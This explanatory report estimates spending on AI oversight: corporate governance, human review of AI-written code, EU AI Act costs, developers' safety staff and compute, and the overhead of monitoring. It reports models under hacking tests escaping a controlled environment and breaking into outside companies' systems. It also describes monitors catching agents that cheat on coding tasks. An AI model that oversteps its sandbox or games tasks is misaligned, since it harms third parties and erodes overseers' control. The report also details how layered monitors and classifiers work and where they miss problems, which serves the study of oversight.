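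Having an AI policy is weak evidence of how much a firm spends on oversight, because a policy is cheap to write and costs about the same however much AI the firm uses. Two people writing one for two weeks, at $150 an hour each, would cost the company $24,000 whether ten employees use AI or ten thousand. The larger expense is enforcing the policy, which most surveys don't ask about. Gradient Flow acknowledges that its yes-or-no questions don't measure the resources behind a governance office.

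Managers may not know how much AI their employees use. *Companies are spending more on AI governance and getting less control* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by DNSFilter, which sells internet filtering software. Only 0.5% of the IT professionals DNSFilter surveyed said their employees used more than ten AI tools. But when it measured its customers' traffic over two business days, 15.2% of the organizations connected to more than ten AI vendors. The customers blocked only 0.75% of requests to generative AI tools, though Pogorelec notes that allowing them can be a deliberate policy.

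In the same survey, 40.3% of respondents said they would put their next additional security dollar into AI security and governance, which suggests that spending is starting to shift in that direction. This is only a stated preference, though, and doesn't show how much money is involved.

McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) is one of the few surveys to connect governance with a dollar amount. McKinsey surveyed about 500 organizations in December 2025 and January 2026 and scored their responsible-AI practices on four levels. The average score was 2.3, and about 30% of organizations reached level three or higher in governance. Organizations that invested at least $25 million in responsible AI scored much higher and more often reported large financial gains from AI.

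McKinsey treats the investment as a cause of the gains, but large, profitable companies can more easily afford the investment and achieve the gains. The $25 million threshold is also of little use for judging ordinary firms. If $25 million were 10% of a company's AI spending, the company would be spending $250 million on AI. At the average of $2,068 per employee that Barrero and colleagues found, it would have about 120,000 employees.

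Lack of money only partly explains weak governance. In Gradient Flow's survey, 45% of respondents said pressure to release products quickly held governance back, and 34% cited a lack of budget or resources. Among small firms, 40% cited budget.

### The cost of human review

The time employees spend checking AI is probably the largest part of most deployers' oversight spending, as at the insurance company. *The hidden cost of AI is now governance* (Slater-Robins, 2026) includes human review in a "less visible layer of costs", along with approvals, testing, audit trails and documentation. Slater-Robins expects governance to cost less in total than licenses and tokens, the units of text that developers charge for. This is true only where employees do little checking or use AI heavily.

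If 100 employees each spend 30 minutes a day checking AI output, and their time costs $80 an hour, the checking costs $4,000 a day, or $1 million over a year of 250 working days. Basic AI subscriptions for all of them, at an assumed $30 a month each, would cost $36,000 a year, so the company would spend about 28 times as much on checking the AI as on buying it.

Heavy users spend much more. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that lets its programmers use AI coding tools without limits. The company's spending on its main tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. The table compares these amounts, and the average from Barrero and colleagues, with the $1 million cost of review.

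| AI bill per employee | Yearly bill for 100 employees | Review as a share of bill plus review |
|---|---|---|
| $30 a month (assumed subscription) | $36,000 | 97% |
| $42 a month (software company, July 2025) | $50,400 | 95% |
| $2,068 a year (average US firm, 2026) | $206,800 | 83% |
| $856 a month (software company, April 2026) | $1,027,200 | 49% |

The result is sensitive to the assumption of thirty minutes a day. At five minutes a day, review would cost $167,000 a year, which is still more than four times the cost of the basic subscription but only 14% of the total at the heaviest users' bill. The company also pays these salaries whether or not anyone checks the AI, so review takes time from other work rather than adding to the company's spending.

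A study by He and colleagues offers the best evidence of what happens to human review as AI use grows. It followed 802 developers at one company and their 196,212 pull requests, which are packages of code changes submitted for approval, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labeled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and the average active developer submitted 44 a month, up from 21 in early 2025.

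Reviewers could not keep up with the number of pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, doubling the load per reviewer. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. To compensate, the company expanded its use of AI reviewers, which went from examining 19% of pull requests to 84%.

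People still did more reviewing in total, but human oversight grew far more slowly than the use of AI. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number that someone reviewed rose about 2.4-fold and the number that received a written comment about 1.7-fold. Spending on Claude Code per developer rose twentyfold in nine months.

The researchers did not measure how long reviews took. If a review with comments takes 20 minutes and an approval without comment takes two, colleagues spend about 3.8 hours a month reviewing each developer's work. At $80 an hour, that time costs about $300. If the $856 bill is the only other cost, oversight makes up 26% of the total. Doubling both review times would raise the share to 41%. Neither percentage includes what the company pays for AI reviewers.

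The drop in coverage seems to be due to higher volume rather than leniency toward AI. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, people were no less likely to review those written by AI, and left about 9% more comments on them. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Among heavy users of AI agents, however, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Many of these organizations develop AI themselves, so their habits are only a rough guide to those of ordinary deployers.

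Less human review may do little harm if AI reviewers catch the same mistakes. At the company that He and colleagues studied, programmers did not undo a larger share of changes than before, which suggests that some of the earlier review was unnecessary. But people undo a change only after they notice a problem, so undiscovered security holes and code that is hard to maintain would not appear in the data.

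### What the EU AI Act adds

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to oversee them. Deployers must assign competent people to this work, monitor how the systems operate, keep their logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. Public bodies and some private firms, including banks that score borrowers, must also assess a system's effects on people's fundamental rights before they start using it.

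The EU AI Act, as passed in 2024, banned certain uses of AI and required deployers to train their staff from February 2025. Most other deployer duties, including those for high-risk systems such as hiring tools, were to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, to as late as December 2027 for hiring, credit and similar uses. With that delay, most of deployers' 2026 spending on these rules would go to preparation.

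When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that human oversight of a high-risk system would cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. It put the price of an average system at about €170,000, or €34,000 a year if the system lasts five years. Oversight would then make up 13% to 19% of the combined annual cost. The Commission also expected suppliers to spend €6,000 to €7,000 per system on meeting the Act's requirements and €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. Deployers will presumably pay part of that through higher prices.

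The Commission's estimate of €5,000 to €8,000 a year would pay for only 125 to 200 hours of human attention at €40 an hour. If the system made 50,000 decisions a year, a reviewer checking them all would have 9 to 14 seconds for each. The Commission made its estimate before generative AI became common, and actual costs depend on how many decisions a person has to check and how closely.

Gartner predicts that AI regulation will reach 75% of the world's economies by 2030 and drive $1 billion in total compliance spending. That figure probably covers mainly software, since Gartner gives almost the same figure for spending on AI governance that year. If human oversight costs what the Commission estimates, $1 billion a year would pay for oversight of well under 200,000 high-risk systems worldwide, with nothing left for software.

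Critics object that compliance money may buy paperwork instead of monitoring. A firm can prepare risk assessments, training certificates and audit files without anyone looking at what the AI produces. The surveys give the objection some support. In Gradient Flow's sample, 75% of organizations had a policy but only 48% monitored their systems. Gartner also warns that point-in-time audits are not enough and recommends continuous monitoring, although Gartner also advises companies on which monitoring products to buy.

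The Act requires monitoring and logs as well as paperwork, and some of the paperwork is useful. For example, a firm needs a list of its AI systems before it can monitor them all. The human oversight requirement is weaker because it sets no minimum time for reviewing a decision. At the software company, a person approved about half of all pull requests without leaving a written comment, and a deployer could document its compliance with the same kind of approval.

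## Safety staff and research budgets at AI developers

Developers rarely disclose how much they spend on testing and safety research, so outsiders have mostly counted employees and publications instead. Neither count converts easily into a spending estimate, because a small team can use a lot of computing power or very little.

### Safety staff at four developers

In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) counted about 373 people working full-time on safety among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%. These figures come from *Safety's rounding error*, Mentat's short digest of the column. Olson called the count "a rough estimate" and argued that investment in safety roles looks tiny next to the money spent on making AI more powerful.

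Developers vary widely around the average. Mentat puts OpenAI's safety staff at roughly 200 and xAI's at two or three. If the total of 373 includes both figures, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have about 170 between them.

Mentat also notes that Olson does not disclose the counting method and that the column does not define "safety". The word could cover alignment research (trying to make models pursue the goals their developers intend), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults), policy work, and "trust and safety" (enforcing rules on users). A company that puts everyone who does this work in one department would appear to have far more safety staff than one that spreads the same people across its product teams.

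A count of full-time staff also leaves out people who do oversight as part of another job. Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees and 170 work full-time on safety, which is 3.4%. If another 500 engineers each spend a day a week testing models or investigating failures, they add the equivalent of 100 full-time people, and the share rises to 5.4%. The count omits contractors too, including some who grade a model's answers to dangerous requests.

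Total headcount is an equally uneven basis for comparison. *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026) examined the jobs that leading developers were advertising in early March 2026. xAI had 27 openings for people to produce or label training data, work that the other companies tend to outsource. Filling those jobs would increase xAI's headcount and so lower the share of its staff who work on safety, while a company that outsourced the same work would see no change in either figure.

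Sales hiring has a bigger effect on the safety share. Over the previous year, sales and related roles had grown from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Research made up 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Denain and Hutcheson caution that advertisements show which roles a company wants to fill, not who already works there, and that one advertisement can lead to ten hires or none. If a developer hires mostly salespeople, its safety share can fall even while its safety team grows. With 200 safety staff among 5,000 employees, hiring 1,000 salespeople would reduce the share from 4% to 3.3%.

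Comparing safety staff with research staff, rather than with all employees, gives a better measure of research priorities. If a quarter of a developer's employees do research, and these include all its safety staff, a 3.4% share of the company is about 14% of the researchers.

### A much lower count

In September 2025, an independent analyst who tallied the whole AI safety field reported far lower numbers for the same companies. The analyst estimated that about 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022.

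| Developer | Technical safety staff, September 2025 tally | Governance staff, September 2025 tally | Safety staff in Olson's count, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 15 | 10 | about 200 |
| Google DeepMind | 30 | 10 | about 170 with Anthropic |
| Anthropic | 40 | not listed | about 170 with Google DeepMind |
| xAI | not listed | not listed | 2 or 3 |

The tally lists 25 people at OpenAI, an eighth of Olson's count six months later. Hiring may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from different definitions of safety staff. The analyst included only teams that worked full-time on advancing technical safety or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), and estimated their size from each company's research agenda and published work. The tally could easily leave out teams that test models before release or catch users who try to make weapons with them.

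One reader was surprised by the tally's small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the analyst agreed that they might be too low, partly because many employees work on safety some of the time. An academic argued that the tally counts people at organizations that call themselves AI safety organizations, and so misses many university researchers. But a staff member at one research institute thought its entry of 25 people was too high, because perhaps only a quarter of its work concerned the risks of advanced AI. The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, with 10 people in one entry and 40 in the other.

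These disputes are about who works on AI safety, which is a different question from who carries out oversight. For example, the non-technical list includes groups that campaign for a pause in AI development, which may influence developers but don't check any AI system. People who investigate a developer's incidents also do oversight, whether or not they consider themselves part of the safety field.

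### Safety's share of publications

Another way to measure research effort is to sort a developer's publications by topic. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) did this for 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. The study used a Google model, Gemini Flash 3, to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities (making AI more powerful) or something else. It rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a curve to show how the share of safety publications changed over time at each company.

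Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind, and fell at Anthropic, which has a reputation for caution. The study calls Anthropic's decline "very robust" and suggests that someone who judged OpenAI and Anthropic only by their recent output might rank them equally. The differences between the companies are less certain than Anthropic's decline because the 90% confidence intervals overlap or nearly do.

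The samples are small. OpenAI's 59 posts come to about six a year, so reclassifying one post could change a year's share by 17 percentage points. A classifier that sees only titles can also make mistakes, since a paper on finding errors in code might be about safety or about a better coding product. The main limitation reported in the study is that it counts every publication equally, whether it took a week or a year. It also compares two company blogs, whose posts are partly publicity, with an index of research papers. According to the study, Google DeepMind's share is the closest of the three to the time researchers spend on safety.

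A reader pointed out that Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the study had not searched. The reader used an AI model to list 15 examples, a large number relative to the study's sample of 86. If most of the missing posts are recent, they could account for much of the apparent decline. The study's author agreed to add the posts in a second version.

A more basic objection is that public data can't show what fraction of work on the leading models concerns safety, because developers publish little of the research that improves those models, which competitors would use, but can often share safety research. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to language models, which lowers the share of its publications that concern safety. The author replied that one might still expect successful results to appear in public after about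 six months. The objector answered that developers rarely release research that helps improve their leading models.

The objection is convincing, and some arithmetic shows how large the distortion can be. Let *s* be the share of research projects that concern safety, *p* the fraction of those that the company publishes, and *q* the fraction of other projects that it publishes. Safety's share of publications is then

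sp / (sp + (1 − s)q)

Suppose 10% of a company's projects concern safety, and it publishes 80% of those but only 10% of the rest. Safety will make up 47% of its publications, almost five times its share of projects. If the company then starts publishing 20% of its other work, safety's share of publications drops to 31%, although the research hasn't changed. Something similar may have happened at Anthropic. The study suggests that the teams behind products such as Claude Code may simply have become more vocal.

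Publication shares are a poor way to estimate oversight spending. They may show a change within one company if its publishing habits stay the same, but these tend to shift as a company grows and has more products to promote.

### How far computing outweighs salaries

In preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic has given outsiders an unusually detailed look at its costs. The company filed a registration statement in October 2026 and amended it several times in November. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's legal structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety.

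In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026) and $3.152 billion on personnel (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million*, 2026). In the third quarter, it spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure (TMTPost, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%*, 2026, in Chinese) and $1.7 billion on staff (Kabir, *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports the total for that quarter in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

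| Anthropic's operating costs | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and infrastructure | $8.9 billion | $9.9 billion |
| Personnel | $3.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Everything else | $4.9 billion | $5.9 billion |
| Total | $17.0 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Computing cost per dollar of personnel cost | $2.84 | $5.82 |

Anthropic spent more on computing in three months than in the previous six. By the third quarter, computing made up 57% of its operating costs and personnel about 10%.

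Part of the increase reflects higher prices. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that $5 billion of the bill was for computing under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than the same computing under multi-year contracts. If that computing had cost half as much, Anthropic would have spent $4.35 on computing for each dollar spent on personnel.

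The ratio depends even more on how one classifies the $2 billion Anthropic recorded for matching its employees' charitable donations, an unusual item. This is more than the whole personnel figure, so it must appear elsewhere in the accounts. Counting it as a personnel cost would lower the ratio to $2.68, although the money goes to charities.

The two main cost lines don't separate safety from other work, and neither does the filing's description of its computing commitments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), the filing lists their purposes as supporting research, model development, customer demand and the company's own use of Claude. Safety work could fall under research, model development or internal use, and a monitor that screens customers' requests might fall under customer demand.

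Safety spending could be large even though these cost lines include no figure for it. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the October version, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wants to sound like a normal company. Investors might welcome a large safety budget as protection against disaster or dislike it as an expense, so the company has some reason to be vague. Rijo adds that in the first November amendment, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach the point, defined in its own safety policy, at which AI dramatically accelerates progress. Reaching that point would trigger additional safety rules.

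Staff costs alone are small compared with these sums. Kabir's figure works out to $107,000 per employee per month, or about $1.3 million a year. At that rate, the 373 people in Olson's count would cost about $480 million a year, or 1.2% of what Anthropic alone would spend on computing in a year at its third-quarter pace. This is probably an overestimate, because other developers may pay less.

The gap between spending on computing and spending on salaries may also widen. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that Anthropic's spending on computing is quadrupling each year, while OpenAI's is tripling. Personnel costs would also have to quadruple each year to keep pace with Anthropic's computing bill.

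### What research computing pays for

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of that went to the final training of released models. The rest paid for experiments at various scales, artificial training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Public discussion tends to focus on final training runs, which makes it easy to underestimate how much computing researchers use.

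Denain and Wu then checked whether two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, followed the same pattern. Both companies had disclosed their research computing costs when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. To estimate the cost of final training runs, the researchers divided the number of calculations used to train each model by the number a chip could realistically perform in an hour, then multiplied the resulting chip-hours by a rental price. They compared these estimates with research spending from a period shifted one quarter earlier, since companies pay for research months before they release a model.

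Final training runs accounted for 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. These estimates have wide margins of error, but final training was a minority of the cost at all three companies. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final training run, so experiments account for a smaller share of the calculations than of the cost.

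Safety teams run their experiments on the same pool of chips as everyone else at the company. If OpenAI had spent $50 million on computing for safety research in 2024, that would have been 10% of the cost of its final training runs but 1% of its spending on research computing.

### From a staff share to a spending share

A hypothetical developer with costs close to Anthropic's has 5,000 employees, 200 of whom (4%) work on safety. It spends $7 billion a year on staff and $40 billion on computing, which is assumed to be split evenly between research and serving customers. If safety staff cost as much as other employees, they account for $280 million of the payroll.

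| Safety's share of research computing | Safety computing | Safety computing and staff | Share of the $47 billion total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.2 billion | $0.48 billion | 1.0% |
| 4% | $0.8 billion | $1.08 billion | 2.3% |
| 8% | $1.6 billion | $1.88 billion | 4.0% |
| 10% | $2.0 billion | $2.28 billion | 4.9% |

The same 200 people can therefore account for 1% or almost 5% of spending. Even if they use research computing in proportion to their 4% share of the staff, they account for only 2.3% of spending, because half the computing serves customers. The safety team would need 8% of research computing for its share of spending to match its share of the staff.

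Most employees at a large developer are not researchers, so a safety team with 4% of the staff and a tenth of the research computing can still have much less computing per person than the average researcher. If this company has 1,250 researchers, including the safety team, they use an average of $16 million of computing each. The safety team would have $10 million per person at 10% of research computing. At 1%, it would have $1 million per person, less than the $1.4 million that each employee costs.

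The safety team's share of total spending also depends on how computing is split between research and customers. If research took 70% of the computing, the share would be 1.2% if the team used 1% of research computing and 6.6% if it used 10%. If research took 30%, those shares would be 0.9% and 3.1%.

A safety team's headcount doesn't show how much computing it needs. Examining an existing model usually takes much less computing than training a new one, so a team could do valuable work with a small allocation. But testing whether an agent misbehaves on long tasks may require thousands of attempts, and a safety method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so the team has to repeat expensive experiments.

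The calculation covers only the dedicated safety team, not engineers who test models part of the time or any AI monitors that run alongside the models serving customers. Including them would raise the oversight share. Applying the extra-cost rule for dual-purpose training would lower it. If a quarter of the computing in the 10% case went to training that the company would have done anyway to make its product more useful, the total would fall to $1.78 billion and the share would fall from 4.9% to 3.8%.

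## Computing power spent on monitoring

A developer's oversight spending goes beyond its safety team, because the AI monitors that run alongside its models use the same expensive chips. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI estimated that its monitors use roughly 20% as much computing as the inference they check.

### What the 20% covers

OpenAI expanded its monitoring after models it was testing for hacking skills escaped a controlled environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. The models also hacked four other services that OpenAI has not named, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have hacking abilities at the level OpenAI's safety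 policy calls "critical".

Until then, OpenAI had mainly monitored its own staff's use of its best models and its largest training runs. It did not monitor all the work in which a model uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, they also cover all inference with tools. OpenAI's requirement does not cover conversations in which Astra only writes text, although The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes it as covering all inference with Astra.

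In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and software rewards the attempts that succeed. These attempts are inference because the model is producing output, even though they happen during training. OpenAI can therefore express the computing power used to monitor a training run as a percentage of that used for inference.

OpenAI is paying for the monitoring for now. A spokesperson told The Register, a technology news site, that the overhead reflects internal research and that customers will not pay for it, The Next Web reports. Customers may still pay eventually, because a company has to recover its research costs through its prices to become profitable. Meanwhile, the chips used for monitoring are not available for other research.

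The 20% is an average, and OpenAI says costs vary substantially across workloads. It also covers only computing. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect something worrying, and the most serious alerts page its safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Keeping those people on call takes staff time, as does building the sealed-off environments in which the models now run.

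### Why the checks come in layers

AI agents at OpenAI were producing more activity than people could watch themselves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, its research organization was getting 3.1 eight-hour workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labor, or about 25 hours of agent activity per person per day. Reviewing it at ten times the speed would still take each person two and a half hours a day.

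Software can read everything, but having a capable AI model examine every step would take a lot of computing power. OpenAI therefore starts with small detectors that check the model's internal activity at every token. They need little extra computing power because they reuse calculations the model has already done. When a detector finds something suspicious, it passes the case to an automated investigator, which uses more computing power and can examine the model's written reasoning, its use of tools and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four layers that come before a human response: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation.

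The total overhead depends on what share of its work each layer passes to the next. OpenAI has not published those rates, so this example uses invented numbers for a three-layer system with a 20% overhead.

| Layer | Share of activity examined | Cost relative to the activity examined | Addition to total overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors | 100% | 1% | 1% |
| Reviewing model | 20% | 50% | 10% |
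| Investigating agent | 3% | 300% | 9% |
| Total | | | 20% |

Running the investigating agent on everything would take three times as much computing power as the original work. If better detectors halved the activity that reached both later layers, total overhead would fall from 20% to 10.5%.

Saving computing power this way means some problems are missed, because the later layers review only what the detectors flag. If the detectors flag 95% of real problems and the reviewing model recognizes 90% of those, only 85.5% reach the investigator, so the system can't catch more than that. A developer can lower the detectors' threshold to catch more, but then has to investigate more false alarms.

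A high overhead also doesn't prove that the monitors work. OpenAI reported in an earlier post, *How we monitor internal coding agents*, that its monitor caught everything employees had flagged on their own, plus other behavior. A reader objected that this was a low bar, since employees may notice only the obvious cases. The October account lists more demanding checks, including tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of internal traffic, and red-teaming.

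### From overhead to a share of all computing

Safety monitoring uses less than 20% of OpenAI's total computing. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* mentions a "20% compute overhead on safety monitoring" but doesn't say what the percentage is of. Calculating monitoring's share of all computing requires two more numbers.

Let the computing that a developer uses for everything except monitoring equal 1. A fraction *f* of it is inference, and monitors watch a fraction *c* of that inference, which is the coverage. The watched computing is then *fc*. If the overhead is *r*, the monitors use *fcr*, which brings the developer's total computing to 1 + *fcr*. Monitoring's share of the total is

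fcr / (1 + fcr)

Suppose inference makes up 60% of computing before monitoring is added, monitors cover 30% of that inference, and they add 20% to the computing used for the inference they cover. Then *fcr* is 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.036, and monitoring takes 0.036/1.036, or about 3.5%, of all computing. With full coverage, it takes 0.12/1.12, or about 10.7%.

| Coverage | Inference is 40% of computing | Inference is 60% | Inference is 80% |
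|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| 30% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| 60% | 4.6% | 6.7% | 8.8% |
| 100% | 7.4% | 10.7% | 13.8% |

At this overhead, even a company that only ran inference and monitored all of it would use only a sixth of its computing for monitors. For a developer with a $40 billion yearly computing bill, close to Anthropic's recent rate, 3.5% would be $1.4 billion and 10.7% would be $4.3 billion. Both are far more than the $280 million payroll of the hypothetical safety team in the previous section.

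Coverage is the weakest input because OpenAI has described which kinds of work it monitors but not how much of its computing that work uses. The 30% in the example is an assumption. Coverage here means a share of computing, which can differ greatly from a share of tasks. A long job in which an agent writes and runs code may use hundreds of times as much computing as a short answer to a customer, so a developer could monitor 5% of its tasks and still cover 30% of its inference.

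The inference fraction is uncertain too. Epoch AI's *OpenAI compute spend* estimates how OpenAI divided its cloud computing bill in 2024, when it owned little AI hardware and the bill covered practically all its computing. Such a breakdown can separate serving customers from research, but research includes a lot of inference, such as the attempts models make during training, evaluations, and the coding agents that researchers use. If serving customers took 30% of the computing and half of the 70% used for research went to running models, *f* would be 65%, more than twice the customers' share.

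A developer can also use different monitors for different work. Suppose customers account for 40% of computing, and the developer checks all their requests with a filter that adds 1%. Internal inference accounts for another 20%, and monitoring all of it adds 20%. The monitors then use computing equal to 0.4% of the original total for customers and 4% for internal work, which together make up 4.2% of the new total. This developer has full coverage for less than half the 10.7% in the table because it uses the more computing-intensive monitors only for internal work, where the risk is greatest.

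### How overhead can fall

Anthropic cut the computing power needed for one kind of monitoring by more than nine-tenths in about a year. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that look for requests and answers that would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. The first version, published in early 2025, ran separate classifiers on users' requests and the model's answers. In Anthropic's tests, it reduced the success rate of attempts to make the model break its rules from 86% to 4.4%.

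The January 2026 version is layered, much like OpenAI's system. A small probe monitors the model's internal activity during every exchange, and a larger classifier examines only the exchanges the probe flags as suspicious. The classifier evaluates the question and answer together, which makes it easier to judge an answer that looks harmless by itself.

| | First version (2025) | Later version (2026) |
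|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Wrongful refusals per million harmless requests | 3,800 | 500 |
| Monitoring's share of all computing, if inference is 60% and coverage is full | 12.4% | 0.6% |

The refusal rates are not perfectly comparable. The 0.38% is the increase over an unfiltered model in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 extra refusals, so chance could have changed it considerably. But the direction of the difference is clear. Oversight budgets leave out the burden that wrongful refusals put on customers, such as the time a biology student loses when they can't get an answer about vaccines. A developer that loses customers this way also has a reason to use weaker filters.

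OpenAI's overhead may not fall as far. Anthropic's filters screen for a narrow range of content, often recognizable from one exchange. OpenAI's monitors check for unauthorized access, data theft and destructive behavior by agents, and whether an action was unauthorized can depend on instructions from hours earlier. The overhead could still fall, because both companies now rely on the same basic method and OpenAI's 20% is an estimate for a system it had only just expanded.

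More efficient monitoring makes the oversight share harder to interpret. A developer that replaced the first classifiers with the second would spend a twentieth as much on them and protect its customers better, but the oversight share of its budget would fall sharply. The share is therefore more informative alongside coverage and some measure of how many problems the monitors catch.

Developers may spend part of the saving on better monitoring. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that a weak monitor watching a stronger agent did better when it used more computing. Extra computing helped more when the monitor could read the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The researchers also improved detection by asking the agent follow-up questions and giving the monitor the reasoning behind the agent's replies, which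 uses still more computing.

### The monitorability tax

A developer can also make a model easier to monitor by changing how it runs the model. Guan and colleagues define monitorability as a monitor's ability to accurately predict a particular property of an agent's actions, such as whether the agent is cheating on a coding task. They score it by multiplying the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that is right on 99% of each kind of case scores 0.98, while one that guesses at random scores 0.25.

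OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that models that reasoned longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model reasoning for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, with a small loss of ability, and its behavior was easier to predict from its reasoning. The smaller model used more computing overall, and OpenAI calls this extra computing a monitorability tax.

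A made-up example shows how the tax combines with the overhead. A large model uses 100 units of computing per token and needs 1,000 tokens for a task, for a total of 100,000 units. A smaller model uses 25 units per token but needs 5,000 tokens, for a total of 125,000 units, so the tax is 25%. A monitor with an overhead of 20% adds another 25,000 units, bringing the total to 150,000, which is 50% more than the large model uses without a monitor.

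The developer would probably record only the monitor's 25,000 units as oversight and treat the other 25,000 as part of the ordinary computing needed to run a model. Under the extra-cost rule for spending with two purposes, both count, because the developer would have used the large model if it had only wanted to do the task with the least computing. Oversight would then be a third of the computing for this task instead of a sixth. Longer reasoning also gives the monitor more to read, which could raise its overhead above 20%.

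The case for using this extra computing power depends on whether a model's written reasoning remains a good guide to its behavior. In tests on OpenAI models, Guan and colleagues found that monitors given only the reasoning did substantially better than monitors given only actions and answers. Reinforcement learning did not materially reduce monitorability in the two large training runs they studied. However, they used only OpenAI models as monitors, which may have biased the results in favor of OpenAI's models.

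OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was less confident in September 2026. He wrote that reasoning now blends with communication that the company has to supervise, and that models are becoming more capable without putting their reasoning into words, according to The Next Web. If that trend continues, the tax will provide less assurance, and developers will need to spend more on other checks to make up the difference.

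### The 2023 promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team for "superalignment", meaning research on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point, for use over four years.

The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had at times struggled to get computing power. Fortune magazine reported that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to receiving 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

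| | 2023 promise | 2026 overhead |
|---|---|---|
| What the computing is for | Research on methods of alignment | Monitors that watch models at work |
| What the 20% is a share of | Computing secured by July 2023 | Inference that the monitors watch |
| How it changes as the company grows | Stays fixed | Grows with the monitored work |
| Nature of the figure | A commitment | An estimate of current cost |

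Both kinds of spending count as oversight, but a company could meet either figure without meeting the other. The 2023 promise would also have shrunk quickly as a share of OpenAI's computing. If the team had received a fifth of 2023 capacity every year while total capacity tripled annually, its share would have been 6.7% after one year, 2.2% after two and 0.7% after three. If it had instead received a single stock of computing spread over four years, its share would have been smaller still. OpenAI's contracts in 2023 probably included chips for later delivery, which would slow the decline, but a fixed amount would still become a smaller share as total capacity grew.

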